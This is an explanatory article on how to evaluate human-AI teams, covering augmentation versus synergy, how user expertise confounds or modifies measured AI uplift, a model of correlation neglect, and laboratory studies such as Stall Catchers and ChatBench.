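# Evaluating human-AI teams: how user expertise, team composition and task design change the result

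## What it means to measure a human-AI team

A human-AI team is any combination of people and AI systems working on the same task, such as a doctor with a diagnostic program or a programmer with a coding assistant. Evaluating a team means measuring how well it performs compared with some alternative. Many studies have done this, with conflicting results. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that access to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, roughly quadrupled beginners' odds of answering hard biology questions correctly.

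Both can be true, because the two trials tested different people. The programmers worked on software they had helped to maintain for years, while the biology participants had little or no experience of complex experiments. The tasks and the AI also differed. The 19 percent figure comes from a test of early-2025 tools. Later data from METR (2026), which ran the programming trial, suggest a speedup, though many developers who disliked working without AI chose not to take part in that study.

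### Three scores

A full evaluation needs three scores on the same tasks: the human alone, the AI alone, and the team. Suppose the tasks are 100 yes-or-no diagnostic questions. The person alone gets 70 right, the AI alone gets 80, and the person working with the AI gets 76. The AI has helped the person get six more questions right. But someone who only wants correct answers would do better to use the AI alone, which gets four more right than the team.

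*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses "augmentation" for a team that beats the human alone and "synergy" for a team that beats both the human alone and the AI alone. The team in the example has augmentation but not synergy.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, express synergy as two inequalities. They call it "complementarity", as many other papers do. Let X be the true answer, H the human's own answer, A the AI's answer and F the team's final answer. Synergy requires Pr(F = X) > Pr(H = X) and Pr(F = X) > Pr(A = X), where Pr(F = X) is the probability that the final answer is right. In the example, the team's 0.76 is higher than the human's 0.70 but lower than the AI's 0.80, so there is no synergy.

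A team can score between what the human and the AI would each score alone. Suppose that out of 100 questions, both are right on 60, only the AI is right on 20, only the human is right on 10, and both are wrong on 10. Alone, the human would score 70 and the AI 80. If the person never changes an answer that the AI agrees with, the team's score depends on the 30 questions where only one of them is right. The team would score 90 if the person always chose the right answer on those questions, and 80 if the person always followed the AI. It would score 76 if the person chose correctly on 16 of them, for instance by accepting the AI's answer on 13 of the 20 questions where it was right and rejecting it on 3 of the 10 where it was wrong. Rejecting the other 7 correct answers is under-reliance, and accepting the other 7 wrong ones is over-reliance.

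Without the AI-alone score, a reader can't tell a good team from a mediocre one. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that changed the task but kept the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy the same. On spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone scored 73 percent, people alone 55 percent and the team 69 percent. On classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone scored 73 percent, people alone 81 percent and the team 90 percent. Only the bird team achieved synergy, meaning it outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. A study that compared only people with and without AI would have made the hotel reviews look like the bigger success, with a gain of 14 points against 9.

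Uplift is the change that AI access makes to human performance, measured against a stated comparison. In the worked example it is 6 points, but it can also be negative. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) use the term in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* but call it a misnomer, because some "uplift studies" find no improvement.

Papers use the term "synergy" differently. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) define it as a gain that comes from the joint work of human and AI and that neither accounts for alone. But the headline figures they report as synergy, 16 and 24 percentage points for two AI models, are changes over the human alone, which Vaccaro and colleagues would call augmentation.

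Synergy is the more demanding standard, but it isn't always the relevant one. Where law, ethics or safety prevents full automation, the useful comparison is between the person working with the AI and the person working alone. If the AI could do the job by itself, a team that performs worse than the AI needs some other justification for the human's time.

### What counts as expertise

The programmers were experts and the biology participants were novices, but "expert" runs together at least three things.

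Domain expertise is skill at the task itself, measured without AI. AI skill is skill at getting good work out of an AI system, which means knowing what to ask, what to check and when to give up on it. People who are good at a task alone tend to be somewhat better at doing it with AI. Riedl and Weidmann analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with a language model. They estimated each person's ability separately in the two conditions and found a correlation of 0.34 between them. The correlation rose to 0.64 among participants who had answered six questions alone, because their solo ability could be measured more precisely. The higher figure is probably the more reliable one. Even so, by their estimate, at least 38 percent of the variance in people's ability with AI can't be predicted from how well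 they do alone.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of novices in a physical laboratory, gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Participants who used the models more did not perform better. The researchers suggest that using the models well may take more prompting expertise than participants had or gained in four hours of training, but this is a guess. Laboratory work also depends on knowledge that is hard to convey in text, so the models may have been less useful even with skilled prompting.

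Users also differ in how well they know the particular setting, which is separate from domain expertise. An expert programmer who has just joined a project doesn't yet know its codebase. Becker and colleagues studied programmers who had, on average, worked on their codebase for five years and made 1,500 contributions to it. Many of them reported that the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge they relied on, such as which odd line of code had to stay because of older data.

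Even in a careful study, it can be hard to separate general skill at a type of task from familiarity with a particular project. Becker and colleagues asked the programmers to rate their prior exposure to each task from 1 ("Never done this type of task before") to 5 ("I am an expert at this type of task"), and found moderate evidence that AI slowed them more on tasks with high ratings. But a high rating could reflect general skill, long familiarity with that part of the project, or both.

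Differences in AI skill also complicate the comparison between the two trials. Only 44 percent of the expert programmers had used Cursor, the main AI coding tool in their trial, before it began, while some of the biology novices had experience evaluating language models and writing prompts for them. Attributing the difference in results to domain expertise overlooks this variation in AI experience.

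Team composition covers how many people and AI systems are on the team, which ones they are, how skilled each is, and who makes the final decision. In more than 95 percent of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Other arrangements exist, but most of the literature on "human-AI teams" is about this one. Zhang and colleagues studied a less usual team, giving each novice several language models to consult and compare.

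### Trials, confounders and effect modifiers

Suppose a company notices that employees who use AI write better reports than employees who don't. The AI may have improved the reports, or the stronger writers may have been the first to try it and would have written better reports anyway. In the second case, writing skill is a confounder because it differs between the groups and also affects report quality, so its effect can be mistaken for the AI's.

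A randomised trial avoids this problem by letting chance decide who uses AI, for example by flipping a coin for each participant. Random assignment, which *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* calls a "powerful but strange idea", tends to put strong and weak writers in both groups in similar proportions. It also tends to balance differences that nobody thought to measure. Researchers can also randomise by task instead of by person. Becker and colleagues did this, so each programmer did some tasks with AI and some without.

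Uplift is measured against a control condition, so its size depends on what the people without AI may use. Both opening trials let participants in the control condition search the web. Zhang and colleagues had them avoid the AI summaries that search engines now display, whereas Becker and colleagues allowed search engines even if these ran on AI underneath. The same AI would presumably look more useful if the control condition excluded web search altogether.

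*Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) notes that randomisation makes the groups alike only on average. If you randomly split ten writers, three of them very good, into two groups of five, all three very good writers will land in the same group one time in six. With several hundred writers, splits this lopsided become very unlikely.

Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, have a simple equation that shows what randomisation does and what it leaves alone. They write the outcome for person *i* as

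Yᵢ = βᵢTᵢ + Σⱼ γⱼxᵢⱼ

Here T is 1 if the person gets the treatment (AI access) and 0 if not. The x's are all the other causes of the score, known or unknown, and each γ is the weight of one of them. βᵢ is the treatment's effect on person i. Subtracting the control group's average score from the AI group's gives the average β among the people who got the AI, plus any imbalance in the x's between the groups, which is the source of confounding. Over endless repetitions of the coin flip, this imbalance averages out to zero, but it may not be zero in any single trial.

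β can still differ from person to person under this procedure. A trait on which β depends is called an effect modifier, and randomisation does not remove its influence. Suppose an AI adds 15 points to a novice's score and takes 5 points off an expert's. Apart from chance, a trial with 80 novices and 20 experts will find an average gain of 11 points, while a trial with 20 novices and 80 experts will find an average loss of 1 point. Even if the researchers in both trials randomise and calculate correctly, they will get opposite results because they recruited different proportions of novices and experts, and neither average will match the AI's effect on any individual participant.

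A sound trial can give an answer that is true only of its own sample. Deaton and Cartwright stress this point and add that the sample is often just whoever was available. Random assignment allows a fair comparison of treatments, but to represent a population, researchers would also need to draw the participants from it at random, which hardly ever happens. Medicine has the same problem. *When randomization is not enough* discusses trials of beta-blockers, a family of heart drugs, that reached different results even though randomisation had made the groups within each trial comparable.

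Expertise can easily be both a confounder, whose influence should be removed, and an effect modifier, which is a finding to report. In the company with the AI-assisted reports, skilled writers may take up the AI sooner and may also gain less from it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, recommends reporting the effect at every level of an effect modifier instead of only adjusting for it.

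### Four ways to control for expertise

When researchers write that they "controlled for expertise", they may have done any of four things, which answer different questions.

The researchers may have held expertise fixed by recruiting only one kind of person. Both opening trials did roughly this, one with veterans and the other with beginners. This limits how much differences in expertise can distort the comparison, but the researchers also learn little about how the effect changes with expertise. Participants with similar domain expertise can still differ in their skill at using AI.

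Researchers may have balanced ability between the groups. Assigning people by coin flip does this on average. Sorting people into ability bands first and then flipping within each band does it more reliably, as does having everyone work both with and without AI. Researchers who can't randomise sometimes match each AI user with a similar non-user, but Deaton and Cartwright point out that this doesn't protect against unknown or unobservable causes. Balance gives a fair average only for the mix of people in the trial, so a trial with 80 novices and a trial with 80 experts could both be perfectly balanced and still give different results.

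Researchers may instead have measured expertise, ideally with a test that participants take without AI before the trial starts. They can then adjust for the score, or estimate the effect separately for people with low and high scores. Both approaches depend on how accurate the measure is. Zhang and colleagues classed people as novices based on their self-reported backgrounds, which is reasonable for identifying people with no biology training but would be much too coarse for ranking people by expertise.

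Finally, researchers may have varied expertise on purpose, recruiting enough novices and enough experts and randomising AI access within each group. This is the most direct way to find out whether the AI helps one group and hurts the other, but it doesn't prove that expertise is the reason. *The impact of moderator by confounder interactions*, a simulation study, notes that randomising a treatment does not guarantee an unbiased estimate of the causal effect of a trait that modifies the treatment's effect. Because only AI access was randomised, experts may also be older, busier or less used to chatbots than novices, and any of those differences could account for a gap in uplift. To show that expertise causes the gap, researchers would have to randomise expertise too, for example by training a randomly chosen half of the participants in the task before anyone uses the AI.

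## A model of how the same AI can help novices and hurt experts

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the earlier example, in which an AI added 15 points to a novice's score and took 5 off an expert's. In the paper's mathematical model, a person answers a question with an AI's help. The result depends on how accurate the AI is, how much of its evidence the person already has, and how the person combines that evidence with their own. Experts tend to have more of the evidence already, so much of what the AI gives them is repetition. If they mistake the repetition for confirmation, they can end up less accurate than they were alone.

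### Evidence, capability and overlap

The model covers yes-or-no questions where both answers are equally likely before anyone looks at the evidence. Kong and colleagues call each piece of evidence a cue. For a physics question, the cues might be the relevant principles, telling features of the answer options, and patterns from similar problems. A cue points towards the right answer on average, but can point the wrong way on any particular question.

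Each cue is a number drawn from one of two bell curves with the same spread, one for questions whose answer is yes and one for questions whose answer is no. The cue's log-likelihood ratio is the logarithm of how many times more probable that number is when the answer is yes than when it is no, so a positive ratio favours yes. The person and the AI each add up the ratios of their own cues and answer yes if the total is above zero.

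Capability, written τ (tau), is the number of cues someone has multiplied by how informative each cue is. A person with capability τ gets a total that lies, on average, τ units on the correct side of zero, with a standard deviation of √(2τ). Dividing the first by the second gives √(τ/2), and so

accuracy alone = Φ(√(τ/2))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With no evidence, τ is 0 and accuracy is 50 percent. A τ of 1 gives 76.0 percent, and a τ of 3 gives 89.0 percent.

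Overlap, written λ (lambda), is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. If λ is 0.9, only a tenth of the AI's cues are new to that person. The person may also have many cues that the AI lacks, which raise their capability but don't lower λ.

Experts should usually have a higher λ than novices. Kong and colleagues prove that if an AI's cues are a random sample of all the cues in a subject, its expected overlap with a person equals the share of the subject's cues that the person has. Someone with 90 percent of the cues should expect to already know 90 percent of the cues the AI provides, whether the AI is weak or strong.

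Real AI systems are not random samples, and Kong and colleagues point out that two systems with different training data can overlap differently with the same person. Most of what an expert knows may also be unavailable to the AI. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same team, gives the example of real-time physical observations, which a doctor can make at the bedside and an AI working from records can't. Such an expert could have high capability and low overlap.

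### How the person combines the two

The AI passes its total to the person, who takes a weighted sum of the two totals and answers yes if the result is positive. The weights depend on two traits of the person, awareness (*a*) and trust (*b*). Awareness runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the overlap the person notices, so they act as if the overlap were aλ. Trust multiplies the weight on the AI's evidence. A *b* of 1 means taking the AI's evidence at face value, below 1 is undertrust, and above 1 is overtrust.

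With H for the human and A for the AI, the weights are

w_H = (τ_H − aλτ_A) / (τ_H − a²λ²τ_A)

w_A = b × τ_H(1 − aλ) / (τ_H − a²λ²τ_A)

and the team's accuracy is

Φ(r), where r = (w_H τ_H + w_A τ_A) / √(2(w_H² τ_H + w_A² τ_A + 2 w_H w_A λ τ_A))

The numerator is how strongly the combined evidence favours the right answer on average, and the denominator is the noise. The last term under the root comes from the overlap, because a misleading cue that is in both totals adds its error to the sum twice.

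If *a* and *b* are both 1, the person weighs the evidence as well as anyone who sees only the two totals can. This is the ideal Bayesian user, named after Bayes' rule for updating beliefs on evidence. A team with such a user is never less accurate than the person or the AI alone, since the user could always ignore the worse source. So in this model, any harm from AI assistance must come from how people use the AI.

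### Correlation neglect

Correlation neglect means treating overlapping evidence as if it were independent. In the model, it is the case where *a* is 0.

A medical example from Amin and colleagues shows how much it matters whether two judgments are independent. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each catch 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people. If only one of them examines a patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is about 6.5 percent, because the disease is so rare that most flags are false alarms. If both flag the patient using separate evidence, the chance rises to 83.1 percent. If instead they read the same scan in the same way, so that the AI flags exactly the patients the doctor flags, the second flag adds no information and the chance stays at 6.5 percent. A doctor who neglects the correlation would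 believe it was 83.1 percent.

In experiments, Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, found that many participants double-counted correlated information, though people differed a great deal. On a scale from 0 (no neglect) to 1 (complete neglect), the median was 0.68 in the main version of the task and 0.65 when the stakes were higher. In a simpler version, the median was 0.00. Complete neglect is therefore an extreme case, and how close people come to it depends on how complicated the task is. The experiments did not involve AI, but a researcher interviewed by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy described the same failure in people combining their own information with an AI's.

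### One AI, a novice and an expert

The following example assumes full trust and no awareness of overlap, so *b* is 1 and *a* is 0. Both weights are then 1, which means that the person simply adds the AI's total to their own, and the formula shrinks to

r = (τ_H + τ_A) / √(2(τ_H + τ_A + 2λτ_A))

In this invented but internally consistent example, a subject has 200 equally informative cues. The AI has 60 of them, the novice 30 and the expert 180. Each cue is informative enough that 60 cues give a τ of 1. If the AI's cues are a typical random sample of the 200, the novice already has 9 of the AI's 60 and the expert has 54.

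| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Cues the person has | 30 | 180 |
| Capability, τ_H | 0.5 | 3 |
| AI cues the person already has | 9 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
| Overlap, λ | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Person alone | 69.1% | 89.0% |
| AI alone | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| Team | 78.5% | 88.0% |
| Change from working alone | +9.4 points | −1.0 point |

For the novice, r is 1.5/√3.6, or 0.791, and Φ(0.791) is 78.5 percent. For the expert, r is 4/√11.6, or 1.174, and Φ(1.174) is 88.0 percent. The novice's team outperforms both of its members, while the expert would have done better without the AI.

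When someone counts some cues twice, their total is only as reliable as a smaller number of cues counted once each. That number is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. The novice's team counts 72 cues once and 9 twice. The weights add up to 90 and their squares to 108, so the team performs like a person with 75 properly weighed cues, compared with the 30 the novice started with. The expert's team counts 132 cues once and 54 twice. Its weights add up to 240 and their squares to 348, so it performs like a person with about 166 properly weighed cues, fewer than the 180 the expert started with. The AI gives the expert only six new cues, and they add less than the team loses by counting 54 others twice.

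Amin and colleagues express the effect of assistance as the value of the AI's new information minus a penalty for using it badly. They prove this for other ways of scoring answers, such as squared error, but the same subtraction works on the accuracies here. An ideal user would raise the novice's score to 78.6 percent, so the new information is worth about 9.5 points, and neglect lowers the novice's score by less than a tenth of a point. For the expert, ideal use would add only 0.05 points, while neglect lowers the score by 1.03. Because the expert had so little to gain, nearly any misuse would leave them worse off.

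The overlap, rather than high capability alone, hurts this expert. If the expert's τ stays at 3 but λ falls to 0.15, as might happen when their expertise lies mostly outside the AI's evidence, the team's accuracy rises to 91.4 percent, a gain of 2.4 points with the same AI and the same neglect. A study that records only whether participants are experts would not detect this difference.

The expert's loss also depends heavily on the assumption of full trust. With no awareness, this expert is hurt only if *b* is above 0.3, and does best at about 0.14, where undertrust cancels out the double-counting. The novice does best at about 1.2. Kong and colleagues estimate that crowdworkers in one online experiment gave the AI roughly a quarter of full trust. If both users did the same, the expert would score slightly above their solo 89.0 percent, but the novice's team would score 74.7 percent, below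 the AI alone. A general warning to trust AI less would therefore protect the expert in this example but hurt the novice.

Awareness can also protect the expert, but at full trust the expert has to notice about 86 percent of the overlap just to break even. Noticing only half leaves them at 88.6 percent.

### Complementarity, impairment and automation

Kong and colleagues divide the possible combinations of AI capability and overlap into three regions, according to who is most accurate. The team is most accurate in the complementarity region, which means there is synergy. The person alone is most accurate in the impairment region, and the AI alone is most accurate in the automation region.

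With full trust and complete neglect, two thresholds separate the regions:

AI assistance starts to help when τ_A exceeds τ_H(2λ − 1)

The AI alone overtakes the team when τ_A exceeds τ_H(1 + √(1 + 8λ)) / (4λ)

When λ is below 0.5, as it is for the novice, the first threshold is negative, so even a very weak AI helps. The novice and the AI together are more accurate than the AI alone until the AI scores about 84.5 percent by itself. Above that, the novice's contribution lowers the accuracy of the final answer. For the expert, who scores 89.0 percent alone, the first threshold is a τ_A of 2.4, so the AI helps only once it reaches 86.3 percent by itself. Above 89.8 percent, the AI does better without the expert. The two should therefore work together only in the narrow range between 86.3 and 89.8 percent, which shrinks as overlap grows and disappears when λ is 1.

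Less trust lowers both thresholds. Impairment becomes possible only when the overlap λ exceeds 1 − b/2, which is 0.75 when *b* is 0.5. But the AI alone also overtakes the team sooner, because the person discounts good evidence.

A stronger AI can make the team worse. When the expert works with an AI that has a τ_A of 0.2 and scores 62.4 percent alone, the team scores 88.5 percent. With an AI that has a τ_A of 0.8 and scores 73.6 percent alone, the team scores 88.0 percent. Overlap is 0.9 in both cases, meaning the expert already had nine in ten of the AI's cues. The stronger AI has four times as many cues, so the expert double-counts more evidence. Team accuracy falls until τ_A reaches about 0.86. Beyond that point, the benefit of more new cues exceeds the harm from more double-counting and the team improves, though it stays below the expert alone until τ_A reaches the 2.4 threshold.

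In the main model, a team can't do worse than both of its members. The main theorem shows that the threshold for helping always lies at or below the person's own capability and the threshold for automation at or above it, so a team that does worse than the person still beats the AI, and vice versa. MIT's press release, published on WebWire as *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (2026), contradicts this when it says that a team with high neglect and high overlap will do worse than either member would alone. It also says that a more capable AI makes matters worse still, which is true only up to the turning point. A team can do worse than both members in two variants of the model: one where the two answers aren't equally likely initially, and the version by Amin and colleagues, where the person estimates a quantity instead of choosing between two answers.

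The theorem also predicts that an AI that is more accurate than a person working alone should not make that person less accurate, however badly they neglect the overlap. If a study finds that it does, something other than correlation neglect is probably involved. The theorem also implies that, as AI systems improve at a task, they should hurt fewer experts, and more experts should find that the AI does better alone.

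### How a study can hide the loss or reverse the gain

Suppose a researcher tests this AI on equal numbers of novices and experts and assigns half of each group to use it. The participants with AI average 83.3 percent and those without it average 79.1, so the study reports a gain of 4.2 points. That average obscures the experts' loss of 1.0 point because the novices gained 9.4. It would stay positive until experts made up about 91 percent of the sample.

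Splitting the results by expertise would show the difference, but the experts' loss is much harder to confirm than the novices' gain. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the novices' gain at the usual 5 percent significance level, a researcher would need about 340 independent answers from novices in each group. Detecting the experts' loss with the same probability would take nearly 17,000 answers from experts in each group. With only a few hundred, the researcher would most likely find no significant effect on experts.

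A worse failure can occur when people choose for themselves whether to use the AI. Say the novices are keener, so that novices make up 80 percent of the AI group and only 20 percent of the control group. The averages are then

AI group: 0.8 × 78.5 + 0.2 × 88.0 = 80.4 percent

Control group: 0.2 × 69.1 + 0.8 × 89.0 = 85.0 percent

The AI now seems to lower performance by 4.6 points, which is more than it harmed the experts, the only people it harmed. The comparison is mostly between novices with AI and experts without it, and the AI doesn't help novices enough to close that gap. Expertise is both an effect modifier and a confounder here.

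This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in a whole population disappears or reverses within the groups that make it up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) illustrates it with figures that the statistician Edward Simpson published in 1951. Half of the treated patients recovered and so did half of the untreated ones, so the treatment looked useless. Yet the recovery rate was higher with treatment for both men (61 percent, against 57 percent without it) and women (44 percent, against 40 percent). The overall rates hid this because women recovered less often than men, with or without treatment, and made up 27 of the 40 treated patients but only 5 of the 12 untreated ones.

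In the strict form of Simpson's paradox, the effect has the same direction in every group but the opposite direction overall. The AI example is a case of the broader amalgamation paradox, because the effects in the two groups have opposite signs and the overall effect of −4.6 points lies outside the range between them. The example would take the strict form if everyone used the AI ideally. Novices would then rise to 78.6 percent and experts would gain 0.05 points, but with the same uneven shares of novices and experts, the AI would still appear to lower the overall result by 4.3 points.

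If novices make up the same share of both groups, the overall difference in percentages has to lie between the effect on novices and the effect on experts. Random assignment makes the shares roughly equal in a large sample, so the first study's overall result could hide the experts' loss but could not turn the overall gain into a loss. An overall odds ratio, however, can fall outside the range of the separate ratios for novices and experts even when the shares match exactly. Pooled odds ratios, such as the fourfold increase in odds from the biology trial, therefore call for caution.

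### Limits of the model

Kong and colleagues describe their decision rule, which multiplies evidence by fixed weights and adds it up, as "a substantial simplification". Real people don't decide this way. They may follow the AI on some questions and ignore it on others, or stop thinking once they have seen its answer. In the model, the AI never changes the person's own evidence, so it can't distract them or make them lazy. The person also knows exactly how capable they and the AI are, which few users know.

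The cues are also a modeling convenience. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that language models don't draw discrete pieces of evidence from a pool, and the formulas require only that the two totals follow bell curves with a certain correlation. This approximation is reasonable when each total combines many small, independent pieces of evidence, but less so when one fact settles the question.

Some of the restrictions matter less than they seem to. Kong and colleagues prove that when one answer is more likely than the other from the start, as with a rare disease, every combination in the impairment or automation region stays in that region, so the two regions can only grow. Amin and colleagues find the same three regions when the person estimates a quantity, and at full trust and complete neglect, impairment again becomes possible once λ passes 0.5. One difference is that complementarity can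 vanish well before overlap is complete, at a λ of 0.75 in their illustrated case.

A bigger gap is that the model covers only a single decision and whether it is right. It leaves out time, so it can't explain why experienced programmers took longer on their tasks with AI. Those programmers complained that the AI lacked knowledge they had, which is a different problem from an AI that repeats what they know.

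The model also leaves out conversation. The person gets the AI's total once and can't ask what it is based on. If the expert in the example could go through the AI's 60 cues and keep only the 6 new ones, they would reach 89.3 percent, compared with 89.0 percent alone. A chatbot that explains its reasoning might allow something like this if the expert checks the explanation, but it might also repeat the 54 familiar cues more persuasively.

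## Laboratory experiments that measure or vary user expertise

The model predicts that an AI will usually help weak users more than strong ones, and that it can make strong users perform worse. To check this, researchers need to know how well people do without the AI. In some laboratory experiments, researchers first tested people alone, then gave them an AI for the same kind of task.

### Same accuracy, different mistakes

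*Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports an early direct test with 58 players of Stall Catchers, an online game that supports Alzheimer's research. Players watch short videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and decide whether the blood in a marked vessel is flowing or stalled. All 58 knew the game, but their skill varied widely.

Each player judged videos in four stages: 20 for practice, 40 alone, 40 with an AI's recommendation and the correct answer shown afterwards, and 40 with a recommendation but no correct answer. Half the videos in each stage showed stalls. The researchers used the second stage to measure the person alone and the fourth to measure the team.

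The researchers scripted the AI's recommendations so they could hold its accuracy at exactly 75 percent while changing which mistakes it made. Each player got one of three versions at random. The balanced AI was right on 75 percent of both stalled and flowing vessels. The stall-prone AI was right on 95 percent of stalled vessels but only 55 percent of flowing ones, because it called too many vessels stalled. The flow-prone AI had the opposite bias.

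The researchers then sorted the players into three groups by their scores alone.

| Group | Players | Alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-performers | 16 | 51% | 67% |
| Mid-performers | 33 | 68% | 74% |
| High-performers | 9 | 88% | 88% |

Low performers gained 16 points, with no clear difference between the three AIs. They would have done even better by copying the AI every time. They agreed with the AI on 77 percent of the videos where it was right and 64 percent of the videos where it was wrong.

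High-performers agreed with the AI on 91 percent of the videos where it was right and 20 percent of those where it was wrong. Most of this gap would have appeared without any advice, so it is weak evidence that they judged the advice skillfully. A player who is right 88 percent of the time and ignores the AI will agree with it on about 88 percent of the videos it gets right and 12 percent of those it gets wrong. The high-performers were slightly above both figures, as if the AI had corrected a few of their mistakes and caused about as many new ones.

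The type of mistake the AI made mattered most for mid-performers. The stall-prone AI raised their average from 70 to 80 percent. The balanced AI raised it from 66 to 70 percent, and the flow-prone AI from 68 to 72 percent. Six of the eight mid-performers with the stall-prone AI scored above the AI's 75 percent, compared with two of twelve with the balanced AI and five of thirteen with the flow-prone AI.

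Inkpen and colleagues attribute this to the players' weaknesses. Working alone, players recognised 75 percent of flowing vessels but only 57 percent of stalled ones. The stall-prone AI caught the stalls they tended to miss, and when it wrongly called a flowing vessel stalled, they could often see the mistake. Players accepted 32 percent of its wrong recommendations, compared with 52 percent of the flow-prone AI's. The three AIs were equally accurate but differed in value because their strengths matched the players' weaknesses to different degrees.

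The evidence for this pairing is thin because it comes from eight people. The researchers' main test for mid-performers also pools scores from before and after the AI was introduced, so it doesn't directly test whether the gains differed.

Individual results are even less certain, because a score based on 40 videos varies by about seven points through chance alone. Eleven of the 33 mid-performers scored lower with the AI than without it, but about eight would have done so even if the AI had raised every mid-performer's true accuracy by the same six points.

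Another problem is that the same 40 videos are used both to sort the players and to set their baseline. Some players will land in the low group because of an unlucky run and would improve next time anyway (regression to the mean). The practice stage offers a rough check. Low-performers scored 53 percent there, close to their baseline of 51, so bad luck explains little of their 16-point gain. High-performers scored 83 percent in practice, so their true level may be somewhat below their baseline of 88, and the AI may have helped them a little. With nine players, the change is uncertain by about five points either way, so the experiment could not reliably detect a one-point loss like the expert's in the model.

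### Separating ability alone from ability with AI

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) is a larger dataset, built from 396 multiple-choice questions in MMLU, a widely used test of language models. Paid online participants each answered three questions alone and then nine with a chatbot, earning ten cents for each correct answer. The researchers randomly assigned the questions, the chatbot's model (GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b), and whether participants had to give their own answer to each of the nine questions before consulting the chatbot.

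Riedl and Weidmann's comparison of 667 people's abilities alone and with AI uses this dataset. Raw scores would be misleading, because someone who happened to draw three hard questions would look less able than someone who drew three easy ones. The researchers therefore used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of questions together. Their version gives each person two abilities, θ (theta) for working alone and κ (kappa) for working with AI:

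Pr(correct alone) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Pr(correct with AI) = 1 / (1 + e^−(κ − β − γ))

Here β is how hard the question is for people alone, and γ is how much that difficulty changes when they have the AI. A person whose θ equals β has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly alone, and a person whose θ is one unit higher has a 73 percent chance. The difference κ − θ is the person's "boost" from the AI.

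A simpler model with one ability per person, which assumes that people who are good alone are always equally good with AI, predicted the answers clearly less well. This supports the earlier distinction between domain expertise and AI skill, but it is harder to determine how much the two differ. The correlation between θ and κ was 0.34, with a 95 percent interval from 0.15 to 0.54. Three questions give little information about a person's ability, and the typical uncertainty about one person's θ (0.91) was larger than the estimated spread of θ across people (0.85).

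The correlation of 0.64 (interval 0.48 to 0.79) comes from people who answered six questions alone. They did a second solo round before getting the AI, so they differed from the other participants in more than the precision of their ability estimates. Riedl and Weidmann also estimated ability separately in the two solo rounds and found a correlation of 0.82 (interval 0.61 to 0.98). Ability with AI is therefore less closely related to solo ability than the two solo estimates are to each other, but the intervals overlap, and the gap is much smaller than one would infer from 0.34.

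Riedl and Weidmann examined whether AI skill might involve theory of mind, the capacity to reason about what someone else knows or intends. They had a language model rate people's messages to the chatbot for signs of it. Giving the chatbot background it lacked would be one such sign. People with higher ratings did better with AI, while the link with their solo scores was weaker and could be zero. This suggests that theory of mind helps people work with AI, but the chatbot responded to the same messages that were rated, so the ratings may simply reflect good prompts. Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that they can't establish from their data that theory of mind causes the better results.

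### Who gains most

The AI helped most when people had low solo ability or faced hard questions. People with high solo ability still tended to score highest with AI, but their lead shrank. Riedl and Weidmann put the reduction at 59 percent, measured by the variance of ability. Variance is in squared units, so the typical distance between people fell by a little over a third. Part of that fall is a ceiling effect, because people who already get nearly everything right have little room to improve.

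Weaker users can gain more without being any better at using the AI. Among participants who answered the same question before and after consulting the chatbot, Chang and colleagues found that 54 percent of wrong answers became right and 10 percent of right answers became wrong. If these rates applied to everyone, a person who gets a share *p* of questions right alone would see their score change by

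0.54 × (1 − p) − 0.10 × p

Someone who scores 30 percent alone would gain about 35 points, while someone who scores 90 percent would lose nearly 4, because the higher scorer has few wrong answers to fix and many right ones they could get wrong. The gain becomes a loss at a solo score of about 84 percent.

Simulations from Riedl and Weidmann's fitted model suggest that the rates at which users correct wrong answers and abandon right ones are roughly constant across skill levels. With GPT-4o, the weakest third of users corrected 69.5 percent of their wrong answers and changed 14.9 percent of their right answers to wrong ones. For the strongest third, the figures were 71.5 and 14.2 percent. Because the formula depends on rates from ordinary online participants, it may not hold for experts, who might be better at spotting the AI's mistakes. But it shows how the same AI could help novices and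 hurt experts even if both groups responded to it in the same way.

Riedl and Weidmann found no participant whom the AI clearly made worse, but three solo questions could hardly establish a loss for any one person. The dataset is also a poor test of the model's prediction that overlapping evidence hurts experts. At the level of trust that Kong and colleagues estimate for these participants, the model predicts harm only if people already have more than about 86 percent of the AI's evidence. They estimate the overlap at 7 to 48 percent, depending on the method and the AI.

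### Two verdicts on the same data

Riedl and Weidmann report that people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone. Kong and colleagues analyse the same dataset and report the opposite, with teams scoring 85.1 percent and GPT-4o alone scoring 88.4 percent. The findings differ mainly because the two papers measure "GPT-4o alone" differently.

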